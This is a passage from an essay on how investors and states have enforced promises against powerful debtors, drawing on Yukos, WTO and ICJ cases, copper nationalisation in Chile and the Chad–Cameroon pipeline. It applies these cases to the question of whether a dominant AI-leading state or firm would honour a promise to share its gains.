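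Individual cases seldom separate the two explanations either. In 2012 Argentina nationalised 51% of the oil company YPF, taking the shares from the Spanish company Repsol. Repsol filed for arbitration under Argentina's treaty with Spain, while Spain and the European Commission threatened to retaliate. In 2014, before any award, Argentina agreed to pay $5 billion in bonds. Either the arbitration or the threat of retaliation could have persuaded it to settle.

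Power alone can't explain Lee and Johnston's result, because the United States was about as powerful in the year before each treaty as in the year after. If the treaties caused the rise in investment, they must have had an effect beyond that of American power. At most, their evidence suggests that a treaty helps attract investment when a powerful state backs it.

If that is right, the partner of a dominant AI leader can expect little from a treaty alone. Every host in Lee and Johnston's data was a developing country, and treaties had a detectable effect only when the other signatory was one of the world's largest economies. Most partners would be weaker than the leader, so their treaties would be more like the 22 that made no detectable difference.

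### After an investor sues

A treaty might also deter a host government from breaking its promises by making disputes public. Lee and Johnston report Allee and Peinhardt's finding that countries received less foreign investment after an investor brought a case against them at ICSID, and less still if they lost. This suggests that breaking a promise can reduce foreign investment even if the government never pays the award. But investors often sue after an economic crisis, as they did in Argentina after 2001, and a crisis drives away investment whether or not anyone sues.

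Desbordes found that two years after companies from one country had sued a host state, fewer new projects came from the companies' home country and more came from elsewhere, though the evidence for the fall is fairly weak. His explanation, taken from Wellhausen, is that companies of the same nationality share risks and resources, so they see a dispute as a warning, while companies from other countries may see a competitor's trouble as an opportunity.

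Both findings can be true. Desbordes's method compares investment from different home countries in the same host, so it can't detect a fall that affects all of them equally. A lawsuit could therefore reduce a host's total investment while improving the position of the claimant's foreign rivals. His data also end in 2010, before Spain began refusing to pay its renewable-energy awards, so they don't show how investors react when a rich state openly resists paying.

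An investor's threat to stay away is weaker if rivals are ready to take its place. If an AI leader stopped paying one country's investors, investors elsewhere might treat the breach as a dispute with that country and offer the leader their own money.

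## What happens when the loser is too strong to be made to pay?

If Lee and Johnston are right, a treaty may be worth little to an investor whose home state can't put pressure on the host. The Russian oil company Yukos is a test case. Its former owners won the largest investment arbitration award in history and have defended it in court since 2014, but they have collected almost none of it.

### The taking of Yukos

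Russia privatised Yukos in 1995, and by 2002 it was the country's largest oil company and one of the ten most valuable in the world. *Yukos v. Russia*, a case summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, describes how the state dismantled it. From July 2003 the authorities prosecuted its managers, including the chief executive, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who supported opposition parties. They also sent the company enormous bills for back taxes and fines, froze its assets, and in December 2004 forced the sale of its main production subsidiary, Yuganskneftegaz. The state oil company Rosneft later acquired the subsidiary at a discount of more than 60%, according to The Moscow Times' *British Court Allows Yukos Shareholders to Pursue Russian Assets in $65Bln Dispute* (2026). Yukos went bankrupt in 2006 and ceased to exist in November 2007.

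The Russian government completed a creeping expropriation of Yukos without ever announcing it. Each step looked like tax enforcement, and some of the tax complaints had substance, because Yukos had abused low-tax regions inside Russia.

In 2005, three holding companies that together owned 70.5% of Yukos brought claims against Russia under the Energy Charter Treaty. Two were in Cyprus and one was in the Isle of Man. Russia had signed the treaty in 1994 but never ratified it. The arbitrators held that Russia had agreed to apply the treaty provisionally from the day it signed, and that the treaty's sunset clause protected existing investments until 2029. Russia objected that the holding companies were shells that belonged to Russians, but the tribunal replied that the treaty's only test was where a company was organised. The owners could therefore use the treaty against their own government,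 though Russia had little reason to fear Cyprus as a home state.

In July 2014 the arbitrators unanimously found that Russia's measures had the same effect as an expropriation (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *Final Awards Issued in 3 Arbitrations Between Former Shareholders of Yukos*, 2014). According to IISD, they valued the loss at $22 billion as of the day of the forced sale and $66.7 billion as of mid-2014, and allowed the claimants the higher figure because the taking was unlawful. They then deducted a quarter for the claimants' own tax abuses, which left just over $50 billion.

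### Winning in court, year after year

The arbitration's legal seat was The Hague, so Dutch courts could set the awards aside. A district court did so in 2016, and an appeal court reinstated them in 2020. In 2021 the Dutch Supreme Court rejected all but one of Russia's objections and sent the last, an allegation of fraud in the arbitration, to a court in Amsterdam. That court dismissed it in 2024, and the Supreme Court rejected Russia's final appeal on 17 October 2025. Meerdink, one of the shareholders' lawyers, writes in *Dutch Supreme Court brings Yukos saga to an end* (2025) that the court did so mainly on procedural grounds. By then, interest had raised the debt above $65 billion, according to *Final verdict in the 'Yukos case'* (2025), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW.

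Courts elsewhere had been waiting for the Dutch courts. English judges suspended their own case for eight years, as WilmerHale's *Investor State Award Enforced Despite Bribery Allegation* (2026) explains. After it resumed, they rejected Russia's claim to immunity, and in March 2026 a High Court judge ruled that the shareholders could enforce the awards. Russia had alleged that the original privatisation involved bribery and that the shareholders had hidden documents from the arbitrators. The judge held that almost none of this would be a defence even if Russia proved it. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Latest Development in the USD 50 Billion Yukos Saga* (2026) reports that he refused to enforce only about $50 million in legal costs, because hidden documents could have affected that part of the awards.

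Russia appealed, and in October 2026 the English Court of Appeal ordered it to put up nearly £1 million as security, citing a "real risk" that it would not pay if it lost (Simson 2026, *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*). The court can press for that sum because Russia wants a hearing, but it has no similar leverage to make Russia pay the $50 billion award.

The shareholders' suit in Washington has been running for a decade. In October 2026 a federal court said it might wait for a higher court to decide a parallel case, and in November it put the suit on hold. The court told the investors that they "face the same hardship, with or without a stay" (Dreid 2026, *DC Judge Pauses Decade-Old $50B Yukos-Russia Award Suit*).

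### What the creditors could find

The best-known assets the shareholders seized were vodka trademarks. Dutch courts let them take the rights to Stolichnaya, Moskovskaya and other brands in Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, and the trademarks sold for €1.6 million in 2024. An English court ruling also led to the seizure of a plot of land in London that belonged to the Russian state. Russian buildings and bank accounts were seized in Belgium too, but OSW reports that a Belgian court cancelled those seizures in 2017 after Russia intervened. In 2015 and 2016, Belgium and France had made it harder for creditors to seize foreign states' property, and many commentators connected the changes to Russian threats of retaliation.

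By March 2026 the shareholders had recovered about $1.9 million, according to The Moscow Times. That is roughly three cents for every $1,000 they are owed, and less than the interest added to the debt on an average day. In the chip deal, breaking the promise costs the leader $4 billion even without a treaty. Adding a treaty with this recovery rate would raise the largest payment the partner could count on by about $120,000.

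A private creditor would struggle to collect $65 billion from the obvious source, the Russian central bank's reserves, some $300 billion of which Western governments froze in 2022. Courts rarely let creditors seize a central bank's property, and OSW points out that the freeze was a political decision, not a court's. The governments holding the money also give much higher priority to other uses, mostly related to Ukraine.

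It's hard to say how much refusing to pay has hurt Russia. It has spent years fighting the award in several courts, and its officials presumably have to think about where they keep state property. But in 2006, well before the award but after Yukos had collapsed, Rosneft sold shares in London and Moscow for more than $10 billion, and BP was among the buyers. From 2014 onwards, sanctions over Ukraine restricted Russia's access to foreign capital so much that any separate effect of the award would be almost impossible to detect.

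Russia also changed its own law. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights, in a separate case, ordered it to pay Yukos's shareholders €1.87 billion. The Russian parliament then gave the country's Constitutional Court the power to declare such rulings unenforceable, and in 2017 the court used that power to release the government from paying. No creditor was going to collect inside Russia anyway, but the government could now say that paying would violate the constitution.

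### When a strong defendant rewrites the rules

In July 2025, as the Dutch courts were finishing with Russia's objections, EU governments were facing claims from Russian and Belarusian investors. The Russian businessman Mikhail Fridman was claiming $16 billion from Luxembourg for freezing his assets under EU sanctions, and Belarus's state potash company was claiming $12 billion from Lithuania. *Targeting Russia and Belarus Through Investment Arbitration* (Hanna, 2025) describes both cases. If the claimants won, European taxpayers would be compensating the targets of the sanctions.

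The EU answered with *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/1494* (2025) and a parallel measure for Belarus. According to the regulation's preamble, member states should not recognise or enforce awards and foreign judgments from investors' claims over the Russia sanctions. The refusal is treated as a matter of public policy, which the New York Convention accepts as a ground for not enforcing an award. Under the same preamble, a government that loses such a case should raise every objection it can, in foreign courts as well as its own.

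Once a member state has used up its legal remedies in the place concerned, the regulation also lets it sue the investor, and anyone who owns or controls the investor, for the damage the claim has caused, including legal costs. If no court in the EU would normally have jurisdiction, one with a sufficient connection to the case may hear it anyway. An investor with assets in Europe could therefore end up worse off than if it had never sued. If it collected an award in Singapore, for example, it might have to give the money back out of its property in Paris.

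These rules apply only to claims connected with the sanctions. They don't stop the Yukos shareholders from using EU courts, since their claim is against Russia and concerns a taking from twenty years ago.

Hanna argues that the measures break the EU states' own treaties, which promise investors arbitration and oblige governments to honour the result. The EU defends the measures as countermeasures, which are normally unlawful steps that a state may take in response to another state's serious wrongdoing. Countermeasures have to be temporary and proportionate, and tribunals have been reluctant to accept them when they harm private investors. Hanna also blames Brussels for presenting the war simply as a Russian invasion. That argument is much weaker, but the treaties and the regulation conflict whether or not he is right about it.

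It is less clear than he suggests how far the regulation overrides the ICSID Convention. Under the final text, member states are to refuse enforcement "with due respect for their applicable international obligations". The European Commission's *Joint Proposal for a Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2025), sent to the Council a month earlier, does not contain those words. Somebody evidently saw the conflict and wanted to leave room for those obligations, but the preamble doesn't explain how a judge should choose between the duty to refuse enforcement and the duty to follow the Convention.

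The EU's twenty-first sanctions package has since widened a related right, which lets European companies recover damages when someone sues them abroad over the sanctions. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *EU's 21st Russia Sanctions Package* (2026) notes that companies can now recover damages from claimants who are not Russian, Belarusian or on a sanctions list.

Many people will think the EU was right, which is part of why the episode matters for a sharing promise. The EU broke with arbitration after the investors had invested, for a reason its courts and voters find respectable. An AI leader in a crisis would probably have a respectable reason too. But the EU could close only its own courts to the investors. Elsewhere its members can merely object and hope, much as Spain has done over its renewable-energy awards. A partner therefore needs the leader to keep valuable property in countries whose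 laws the leader can't rewrite and whose governments it can't frighten into rewriting them.

### Rulings against great powers

If the partner is a state, it might take the leader to an international court. Three well-known cases suggest what the partner could expect.

In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, for mining its harbours and arming the Contra rebels. The United States argued that the court had no jurisdiction, and withdrew from the case when the judges disagreed. In June 1986 the court ruled that the United States had broken international law and owed Nicaragua reparations. The UN Charter allows a state that wins at this court to ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, but the United States has a veto there, which it used in July and again in October 1986. The General Assembly then voted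 94 to 3 to call for compliance, but its resolution was not binding. That autumn the United States also enacted a $100 million aid package for the Contras.

Nicaragua never won a final award of damages. Its voters replaced the Sandinista government in 1990, and the new government, which wanted American aid, dropped the case the following year. The United States had meanwhile withdrawn its general consent to be sued at the court, and hasn't restored it. The ruling embarrassed Washington and may have helped American opponents of the Contras a little, since Congress was already bitterly divided over them. But Nicaragua couldn't collect, and the United States bought off the claim cheaply because Nicaragua needed its help more than the judgment.

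The Philippines asked a tribunal under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea to rule on China's claims in the South China Sea. China refused to take part. In July 2016 the tribunal held that China's claim to historic rights over most of the sea had no legal basis, and that China had violated Philippine rights in the Philippines' exclusive economic zone. China called the award null and void and kept the artificial islands it had built.

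The new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, chose not to press the award. He went to Beijing in October 2016 and came home with about $24 billion in promised Chinese investment and loans, much of which never arrived. His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., took the award up again. Chinese ships kept blocking Philippine boats and firing water cannon at them, but the Philippines gave American forces access to four more bases in 2023 and signed a defence pact with Japan in 2024. Both were setbacks for China. It would probably have suffered some of this without the award, because its ships frightened its neighbours, but the ruling gave the Philippines' friends a common legal position to support. The Philippines gained allies from the award, but this took years and didn't restore its fishing grounds.

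The third case was about online gambling. Antigua and Barbuda, with fewer than 100,000 people, had built an industry of betting websites for American customers, and the United States shut them out. Antigua complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003 and won. The WTO cannot force a member to change its laws, but it can allow the winner to retaliate by suspending trade benefits of equal value. Antigua asked to suspend $3.4 billion a year, and in 2007 the arbitrators allowed $21 million a year.

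Even $21 million was hard for Antigua to use. Roughly half of its imports came from the United States, so tariffs would have raised prices for Antiguans while hardly any American exporter would have noticed. The arbitrators therefore let Antigua suspend its protection of American copyrights, patents and trademarks instead. For example, it could have sold American films online without paying the studios. The WTO gave the final go-ahead in 2013, and American officials warned that this would be theft and would scare off foreign investors. Ten years later, Antigua had still not suspended the protections.

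The United States announced in 2007 that it would remove gambling from its trade commitments. WTO rules required it to compensate members affected by the change, and it reached deals that gave the EU, Japan and Canada better access to other American service markets. None of these large economies had brought the case, and the small country that had won it got no compensation.

### Why strong states often comply all the same

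Even powerful states sometimes comply with rulings they dislike. In 1872 an arbitration tribunal in Geneva ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million because it had let British shipyards build the *Alabama* and other warships for the Confederacy. Britain had the strongest navy in the world, but it paid the following year. One reason was that it wanted other neutral countries to follow the same rule. Britain owned far more merchant ships than anyone else, so it would have the most to lose in the next war if neutral countries could build raiders for its enemies without consequences.

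Other losers have complied because the winner could hurt them. In March 2002 President George W. Bush put tariffs of up to 30% on imported steel. After the WTO ruled against the tariffs, the EU prepared to retaliate with $2.2 billion in tariffs on products from politically important states, such as Florida oranges. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003. Complying required only that he end them, because WTO remedies normally don't cover past harm. The United States had kept the tariffs for some twenty months and owed no refunds. A sharing promise requires much more, since the leader would have to hand over money it already holds.

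Brazil had the leverage that Antigua lacked. It won a WTO case over American cotton subsidies, and in 2010 it was ready to retaliate by more than $800 million a year, including against intellectual property. Antigua could also retaliate against American intellectual property, but Brazil's large market made its threat believable. The United States agreed to pay $147 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers while it continued to subsidise its own farmers, and in 2014 it paid another $300 million to end the dispute.

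China has also complied with trade rulings. It scrapped its export quotas and duties on rare earths in 2015 after losing at the WTO, a year before it rejected the South China Sea award. Russia has paid the Yukos shareholders nothing voluntarily, but it did settle a smaller award. It had seized the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Dutch-flagged Greenpeace ship, and boycotted the arbitration. The tribunal ordered it to pay the Netherlands €5.4 million. In 2019 Russia paid €2.7 million in a settlement, while still insisting that it had no obligation under the award.

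So the debtor's identity explains only part of what happens. The same governments paid in some disputes and refused in others, and they were more willing to pay when the sum was small, when the winner could retaliate, or when they wanted to be able to rely on the rule themselves. These motives all affect *L*, the leader's loss from breaking its word. A powerful AI leader that still trades with everyone might have a large *L* for ordinary disputes, but it still might not hand over a tenth of its AI profits.

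The reassuring cases are also a skewed sample, because governments can often see which rulings a great power would reject and may not bother to seek them. The United States had never lost an investor–state case as of 2024, so we can't tell from its record whether it would pay a very large award. Great powers can also withdraw from rules that have become inconvenient. The United States blocked the appointment of new judges to the WTO's Appellate Body until, in December 2019, it had too few to hear a case. After that, a government that lost a case could block the ruling by filing an appeal that the Appellate Body couldn't hear.

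### Gunboats and suspended aid

Before the First World War, governments sometimes made other countries pay their foreign creditors. In December 1902 British, German and Italian warships blockaded Venezuela, which owed money to their citizens. Two years later President Theodore Roosevelt announced that the United States would police its neighbours, partly to deny European navies an excuse to intervene. In 1905 American officials took over the Dominican Republic's customs houses and used the revenue to pay the country's creditors.

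The economic historians Kris Mitchener and Marc Weidenmier think this worked. In *Empire, Public Goods, and the Roosevelt Corollary* (2005), they found that the bonds of countries in the American sphere of influence rose by 74% on average after Roosevelt's announcement and the actions that made it believable. In later work on the decades before 1914, they studied what they called supersanctions, in which outsiders used military pressure or took control of a defaulter's finances. Countries under supersanctions got out of default sooner and could then borrow more cheaply.

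The political scientist Michael Tomz doubts that the threat of force kept debtors paying. In *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), he found that countries in default were not noticeably more likely than others to face military threats from their creditors' governments. Many of the famous interventions had other main causes. In Venezuela, the European governments cared more about injuries to their citizens and damage to their property during a civil war than about unpaid bonds. Investors also didn't charge lower interest to countries that a navy could easily reach. Tomz thinks they judged borrowers by their reputations.

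These results are compatible, because a blockade can be effective without being likely. Mitchener and Weidenmier mostly examine what happened after an outside power stepped in, while Tomz asks how often a default led one to do so. If both are right, military intervention would have helped an investor in 1900 recover money after a default, but it would have been unwise to lend on the expectation that it would happen.

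International law once allowed states to back arbitration with force. A Hague convention of 1907 banned them from using force to recover contract debts, except when the debtor refused arbitration or failed to comply with the award. The UN Charter of 1945 removed that exception, along with most other lawful uses of force. Investment arbitration developed afterwards, so states cannot lawfully use force to collect its awards.

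Governments turned to economic pressure instead. The Hickenlooper Amendment, the American law on cutting aid after expropriations, arose from a dispute with Brazil, which nationalised a telephone company in 1962 and was slow to agree on compensation. The law was used once, against Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) in 1963, and at first it led only to more nationalisations. After an election in 1965, a new government agreed to compensate the companies, and the aid resumed. The sanction may therefore have helped in the end, but only after voters had removed the government it targeted.

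Thomas and Worrall report that similar experiences in Peru and Bolivia persuaded many Americans that cutting aid was as likely to endanger their property abroad as to protect it. Congress gradually weakened the law, and by 1973 it was no longer enforced. The United States had a much larger economy than the host countries, and its governments could also have punished them by denying export credit or opposing loans from international lenders. They seldom did, because they didn't want to damage relations. A government has to weigh a mining company's claim against military bases, votes at the UN and everything else it wants from the host.

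All these enforcers were pressing weaker debtors. The best example of a strong debtor in the age of gunboats is the United States. In the early 1840s eight American states and the territory of Florida stopped paying their bonds, many of which belonged to British investors, but Britain did not send a fleet. Mississippi repudiated its debts and has never paid them. Monaco later acquired some of the bonds and tried to sue, but the US Supreme Court ruled in 1934 that it couldn't do so without Mississippi's consent.

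Yet most of the defaulting states had started paying again by the end of the 1840s. In a 1996 study, the economist William English pointed out that foreign creditors could not punish the states, since British investors could not sue them and the federal government protected them from attack. He concluded that the states paid because they wanted to borrow again.

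## Which private safeguards have protected investors?

Investors who can't count on a court or a navy to protect them sometimes build their own safeguards into a deal before they spend anything. A company may keep a vital part of the business outside the host country, bring in banks that the host would not want to offend, or buy insurance. Three questions help to compare these safeguards: who has to act if the host breaks its promise, whether they can still act after power has shifted towards the host, and whether they would benefit from acting.

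A bank that can refuse a host government its next loan has leverage only while that government wants to borrow. A rival company can refuse to buy seized copper, but it may make more money by buying it cheaply.

### Two copper companies in Chile

In the 1960s two American companies, Kennecott and Anaconda, ran Chile's largest copper mines. *Transnational Strategies of Protection and Defense by Multinational Corporations* (1973), by the political scientist Theodore Moran, compares how they prepared for nationalisation. *How Kennecott Succeeded in a Long-term Plan to Cut its Losses* (Simpson, 2011) gives the details and seems to follow Moran's account closely.

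Kennecott had invested only $53 million in its mine, El Teniente, between 1945 and 1965. Robert Haldeman, who ran its Chilean business, had thought since the mid-1950s that Chile would sooner or later take the mine. But output would soon decline unless somebody paid for a large expansion. When President Eduardo Frei demanded a Chilean share in the mines in 1964, Kennecott surprised his negotiators by offering 51%. It then lent the $80 million sale price to the new joint company to help pay for the expansion. The US Export-Import Bank lent another $110 million, and Kennecott put in no new money of its own.

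Kennecott also got Chile to cut the mine's tax rate from over 80% to 44% and to let the company manage the mine for at least ten years. It then took steps to make a seizure hurt others too. It insured the $80 million with the US government and had the Chilean state guarantee the loan under New York law. It also sold future copper to customers in Europe and Asia on long contracts, then raised $45 million by selling two groups of banks, one European and one Japanese, the right to collect those customers' payments. Haldeman said the aim was that nobody could expropriate Kennecott without "upsetting relations to customers, creditors, and governments on three continents".

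Anaconda had invested $347 million in Chile over the same twenty years and earned two-thirds of its profits there, compared with 13% for Kennecott. Anaconda refused to sell a share of its main mines and promised to expand them instead. Two years later, as Time's *Chile* reported, it decided that selling was better than the outright expropriation the Chilean left was demanding. It sold 51% for $197 million, which Chile paid in state bonds.

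Both companies lost their mines in July 1971, when the Chilean congress, under the socialist president Salvador Allende, voted unanimously to nationalise the mines and cancelled the companies' contracts. Edwards (2025) explains in *Expropriation Without Compensation* that officials calculated compensation from each mine's book value, and that Allende had them subtract all profits since 1955 above 12% of book value a year. By this calculation, El Teniente owed Chile $310 million and Anaconda's two big mines owed $78 million.

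Kennecott had designed its alliances for a milder government than the one it faced. While it was building them, Moran notes, people in Santiago generally expected the next president to be a Christian Democrat or a conservative, who might give way to a little foreign pressure. Chile also avoided hurting the company, the banks and the customers all at once. Its state copper company took over the joint companies' debts, about $700 million, and went on selling copper at the London price. Although Chile soon had to ask its creditors for more time, the banks and customers had no particular reason to fight for Kennecott's management contract.

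The American insurer, by then a government agency called the Overseas Private Investment Corporation (OPIC), had to act because it had signed a contract. Chile announced in February 1972 that it would pay Kennecott $84 million on the loan, but it missed the instalments due at the end of that year and in mid-1973. GAO, the US government's auditor, reported that OPIC had to pay them instead. After General Augusto Pinochet overthrew Allende in September 1973, Chile agreed to repay OPIC $7.8 million for the missed instalments, according to *Chile*, a collection of articles on the period.

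Anaconda had insurance as well, but OPIC rejected its claims for about $154 million on its two main mines. OPIC argued that the decisive events happened in 1969, when Anaconda held only standby cover that it had chosen not to activate. GAO's *Examination Of Financial Statements Of The Overseas Private Investment Corporation* (1976) records that arbitrators ruled for Anaconda in July 1975 and that OPIC went to court to overturn their decision.

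By that time Chile had settled with both companies, because the new military government wanted good relations with the United States.

| | Kennecott | Anaconda |
|---|---|---|
| Position before the coup | Guaranteed loan worth at least $93 million with interest | Insurer had rejected claims for $154 million |
| Settlement with Chile in 1974 | $68 million | $253 million, mostly in notes due by 1984 |
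| Amount claimed from Chile | $276 million | $325 million |

Business scholars often say that Kennecott's alliances protected it completely. Eden and Molot (2002), in *Insiders, outsiders and host country bargains*, write that Kennecott received nearly full compensation and Anaconda none. That was roughly true in 1972, but Anaconda later recovered 78% of its claim. Kennecott's loan seems to have been separate from its settlement, since OPIC's accounts still listed the notes in mid-1975. The two total $161 million, between 44% and 58% of what Kennecott wanted, depending on whether its claim included the loan.

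Kennecott was better placed than Anaconda because the insured part of its money didn't depend on who governed Chile, whereas Anaconda needed a coup to recover its money. Kennecott had also taken out about $115 million in profits between 1964 and 1970, from a mine with a book value of $69 million at the start of that period, so it could afford a disappointing settlement.

Its alliances probably did little to turn Washington against Allende. In September 1970, ten months before the nationalisation, President Richard Nixon decided to keep him from taking office, mainly for Cold War reasons. Even the friendly dictatorship that followed Allende gave the companies only money, and Fortin points out in *The Copper Policy of the Chilean Junta* that the mines stayed with the state.

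### Keeping the host in need

An investor can protect itself without an ally by holding back something the host wants. It can do this by investing in stages, which Thomas and Worrall recommend on the basis of their model. They also quote later research by Moran, which found that planners at chemical and petrochemical companies split up their investments in ways that made little engineering or economic sense, so they would have something new to offer whenever the host government asked for more. This safeguard leaves the company with a less efficient plant.

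Know-how can also protect investors, if the host can't get it elsewhere. The CIA expected Chile to lose a good deal from nationalisation because technicians were leaving and discipline in the mines was breaking down. It estimated that earnings could be some $600 million lower between 1971 and 1976 if output stayed 20% below plan. Output in 1971 fell far short of the companies' plans, at 712,000 tonnes instead of more than a million. But by Moran's figures it was still 13% higher than in the companies' best year, so Chile ran the mines well enough to keep them.

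A company can withhold a secret more easily than a skill that local workers already practise. In 1977 India's government told Coca-Cola to reduce its stake in its Indian business to 40% and hand over its know-how, including the formula for the drink. The company left the country instead. A government-backed substitute called Double Seven never became very popular, and Coca-Cola returned in 1993, after India had opened up to foreign investors. Coca-Cola kept its formula secret, but this didn't save its Indian business, since India could manage without the brand for sixteen years.

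Spare parts are harder to do without. Iran bought 79 F-14 fighters from the United States before its 1979 revolution. Afterward the United States stopped supplying parts, and many of the planes were soon unable to fly. But Iran stripped some planes to repair others, bought parts from smugglers and learned to make more of its own, and it kept some F-14s in service for decades. Cutting off parts can do a lot of damage in the first few years, but it also gives the host a strong reason to find a substitute.

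Companies can also spread production over several countries, so that no government can seize a complete business. The oil industry provides both the best evidence for this safeguard and a warning about it. Iran nationalised the British-owned Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in 1951 and acquired the world's largest refinery. But Iran had few tankers, and a handful of Western companies controlled most of the shipping and sales. They replaced Iranian oil with extra output from Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq, while Anglo-Iranian threatened to sue anyone who bought from Iran. Iran's exports almost stopped. After a 1953 coup backed by Britain and the United States, Iran let a group of Western companies run its oil industry again, though it remained the formal owner.

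When Iraq nationalised its main Western oil consortium in 1972, the companies again threatened buyers with lawsuits, and Iraq offered its oil at a discount. According to press reports that Moran collected, Japan refused to buy until there was a settlement, but France accepted a ten-year supply on the terms that had applied before the seizure. France's purchase was enough to weaken the boycott. Spreading production works best when a few parties control the other stages and would lose more by dealing with the host than by refusing.

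Supply chains inside the host country can also protect a foreign company. Leslie Johns and Rachel Wellhausen (2016) argue in *Under One Roof* that when a government breaks a contract with one company, it also harms the firms that buy from or sell to that company. Those firms therefore have a reason to defend it, and a government that cares about them will hesitate to break the contract even if it doesn't care about the foreign company. Their evidence comes from international data on investment disputes, a survey of American subsidiaries in Russia, and cases from Azerbaijan.

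The argument is strongest when a seizure would stop production. If the plant keeps running under a new owner, a supplier may not object as long as it still gets paid. Kennecott's foreign customers were in much the same position, since they could keep buying copper if the mine stayed open under a new owner.

### Insurers, lenders and local partners

With political risk insurance, an investor's loss also injures the insurer, which has a legal duty to pay the investor. A case file published by the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (2020) describes one example. OPIC had insured the American copper company Phelps Dodge's stake in an Iranian business called SICAB. After the revolution, OPIC paid Phelps Dodge in June 1981 and received the rights to 90% of its shares in return. Phelps Dodge kept the rest because American law required the investor to bear at least a tenth of the risk. The two then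 sought compensation from Iran together.

The United States now had a financial interest in a dispute that had begun with one company. It also had bargaining power, because it had frozen some $12 billion of Iranian assets during the hostage crisis. Under the agreement that ended the crisis, $1 billion of them went into an account to pay awards to American claimants, and Iran had to replenish the account when it ran low. Insurance alone would have moved the loss to American taxpayers without giving anyone a way to recover it.

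Insurers have their own reasons not to pay. OPIC rejected Anaconda's claims and also one from the telephone company ITT, which had tried to stop Allende from becoming president. Arbitrators upheld ITT's claim too, and OPIC settled, as Dow Jones News Service's *ITT Settles Chile Claims with OPIC* reports. The aluminium company Revere blamed a new Jamaican tax for ruining its plant. Multinational Monitor (1978), a magazine critical of OPIC, reports that arbitrators awarded Revere $1.1 million, although it had invested $97.6 million. The plant had never made a profit, and political risk insurance doesn't cover losses from a bad investment.

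One very large loss can also be too much for an insurer. In mid-1973 OPIC had $142.5 million in its insurance reserve and faced possible costs of $394 million on claims already filed, most of them from Chile. Its policyholders were safe because Congress had backed its contracts with the full credit of the United States. Time's *Insurance against revolution* later put OPIC's payments over Chile at $316 million, to fifteen companies, and said OPIC expected to recover most of the money from the Chilean government.

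The World Bank has its own insurer, the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA), founded in 1988. Its members include the countries that host the insured investments. Thomas and Worrall thought that their membership might put some peer pressure on a government tempted to expropriate, but that the effect would probably be small. A developing country also has a more practical reason not to leave MIGA with a loss, since it may want to borrow from the World Bank. In 2000 MIGA paid Enron $15 million for a power project that Indonesia had suspended, and Indonesia later reimbursed MIGA.

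Investors evidently still value this kind of cover. Codelco, the state company that now owns Chile's nationalised copper mines, borrowed from a French bank in 2024 under a $765 million MIGA guarantee against non-payment, according to Early Warning System's *Corporacion Nacional del Cobre de Chile* (2024). But the World Bank has much less influence over a rich country that doesn't need its loans. A partner worried about an American promise would be asking the Bank to put pressure on the United States, its largest shareholder.

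Local co-owners have a different kind of influence, because they live in the host country and may know its ministers. Chile's government once forced Standard Oil of New Jersey and Royal Dutch Shell to admit a Chilean company, COPEC, to their oil cartel. Bucheli found in *Multinational Corporations, Business Groups, and Economic Nationalism* that this benefited the foreign companies, because COPEC's ties to powerful Chilean business groups helped protect the whole cartel from hostile governments.

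Such ties can become a liability when a government falls. In the 1990s several foreign power companies in Indonesia took relatives or friends of President Suharto as partners. After he lost power in 1998, those partnerships made the contracts look corrupt and helped the state electricity company justify renegotiating them. A local partner may also want the foreigner's share for itself. It's a useful ally only as long as it has influence and expects to earn more with the foreigner than without.

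### The Chad–Cameroon pipeline

In the late 1990s the World Bank tried to make Chad's government keep a promise to share its gains from oil. Chad was one of the poorest countries in the world, and its oil was more than a thousand kilometres from the sea. A group of companies led by ExxonMobil planned to pump it through a pipeline to the coast of Cameroon, in a project that would cost around $4 billion. The Bank and its private-sector arm provided only about a twentieth of the money, but the companies insisted on having them involved as protection against political risk.

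The Bank in turn worried about what Chad would do with the income. President Idriss Déby had taken power by force in 1990, and his government had a poor record on corruption and human rights. The Bank therefore made its support conditional on a law governing how Chad would spend its royalties and dividends from the first three oil fields. Chad's parliament passed the law at the end of 1998.

The companies were to pay this money into an account at Citibank in London, which would first deduct the instalments on the pipeline loans. A fund for future generations would get 10% of the rest. Health, education, roads and other priorities would get 72%, the oil region 4.5%, and the general budget 13.5%. A committee with members from outside the government had to approve the spending.

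From the start, the law didn't cover taxes on the companies' profits, income from any new oil fields, or signing bonuses. In 2000 the government spent over $4 million of a $25 million signing bonus on weapons.

Oil began to flow in July 2003. By late 2005 Chad's government was short of cash and fighting rebels in the east. In December parliament changed the law to abolish the fund for future generations, raise the general budget's share to 30%, and add security to the list of priorities. Chad had promised in its loan agreement not to weaken the law in this way.

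The Bank responded in January 2006 by suspending $124 million in loans to Chad, which led to a freeze on the London account. Déby then threatened to stop the oil. Prices were high, the companies wanted to keep pumping, and rebels reached the capital in April. The Bank began to release the money that month. In July it accepted a new arrangement, under which Chad promised to spend 70% of its budget on programmes to reduce poverty.

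Its involvement didn't fully protect the investors either. In August 2006 Déby ordered ExxonMobil's two partners, Chevron and Petronas, to leave the country over a tax dispute. Chad let them stay after they paid about $280 million.

In September 2008 Chad repaid the roughly $66 million it still owed the Bank, years ahead of schedule. By then it was earning well over $1 billion a year from oil. The Bank withdrew from the project, and in 2009 its own evaluators concluded that the pipeline had been a technical and financial success but had failed to reduce poverty or improve government.

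John Gould and Matthew Winters's *An Obsolescing Bargain in Chad* (2007) had already described the Bank as being in the foreign investor's position. Before construction, the Bank could stop the project by refusing to take part. While Chad was in debt, it could freeze the account and hold up other aid. It could not write Chad's budget, stop parliament from changing the law, or make the oil companies risk their own business to defend the poor. A longer loan would have extended the Bank's influence over the account, but Déby's threat to turn off the oil worked while the loan was still outstanding.

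The oil companies did better than Chad's poor. ExxonMobil ran the fields for almost twenty years and then sold its stake to Savannah Energy, a small British company, in December 2022. Chad nationalised the stake three months later.

### Merchants who stayed away together

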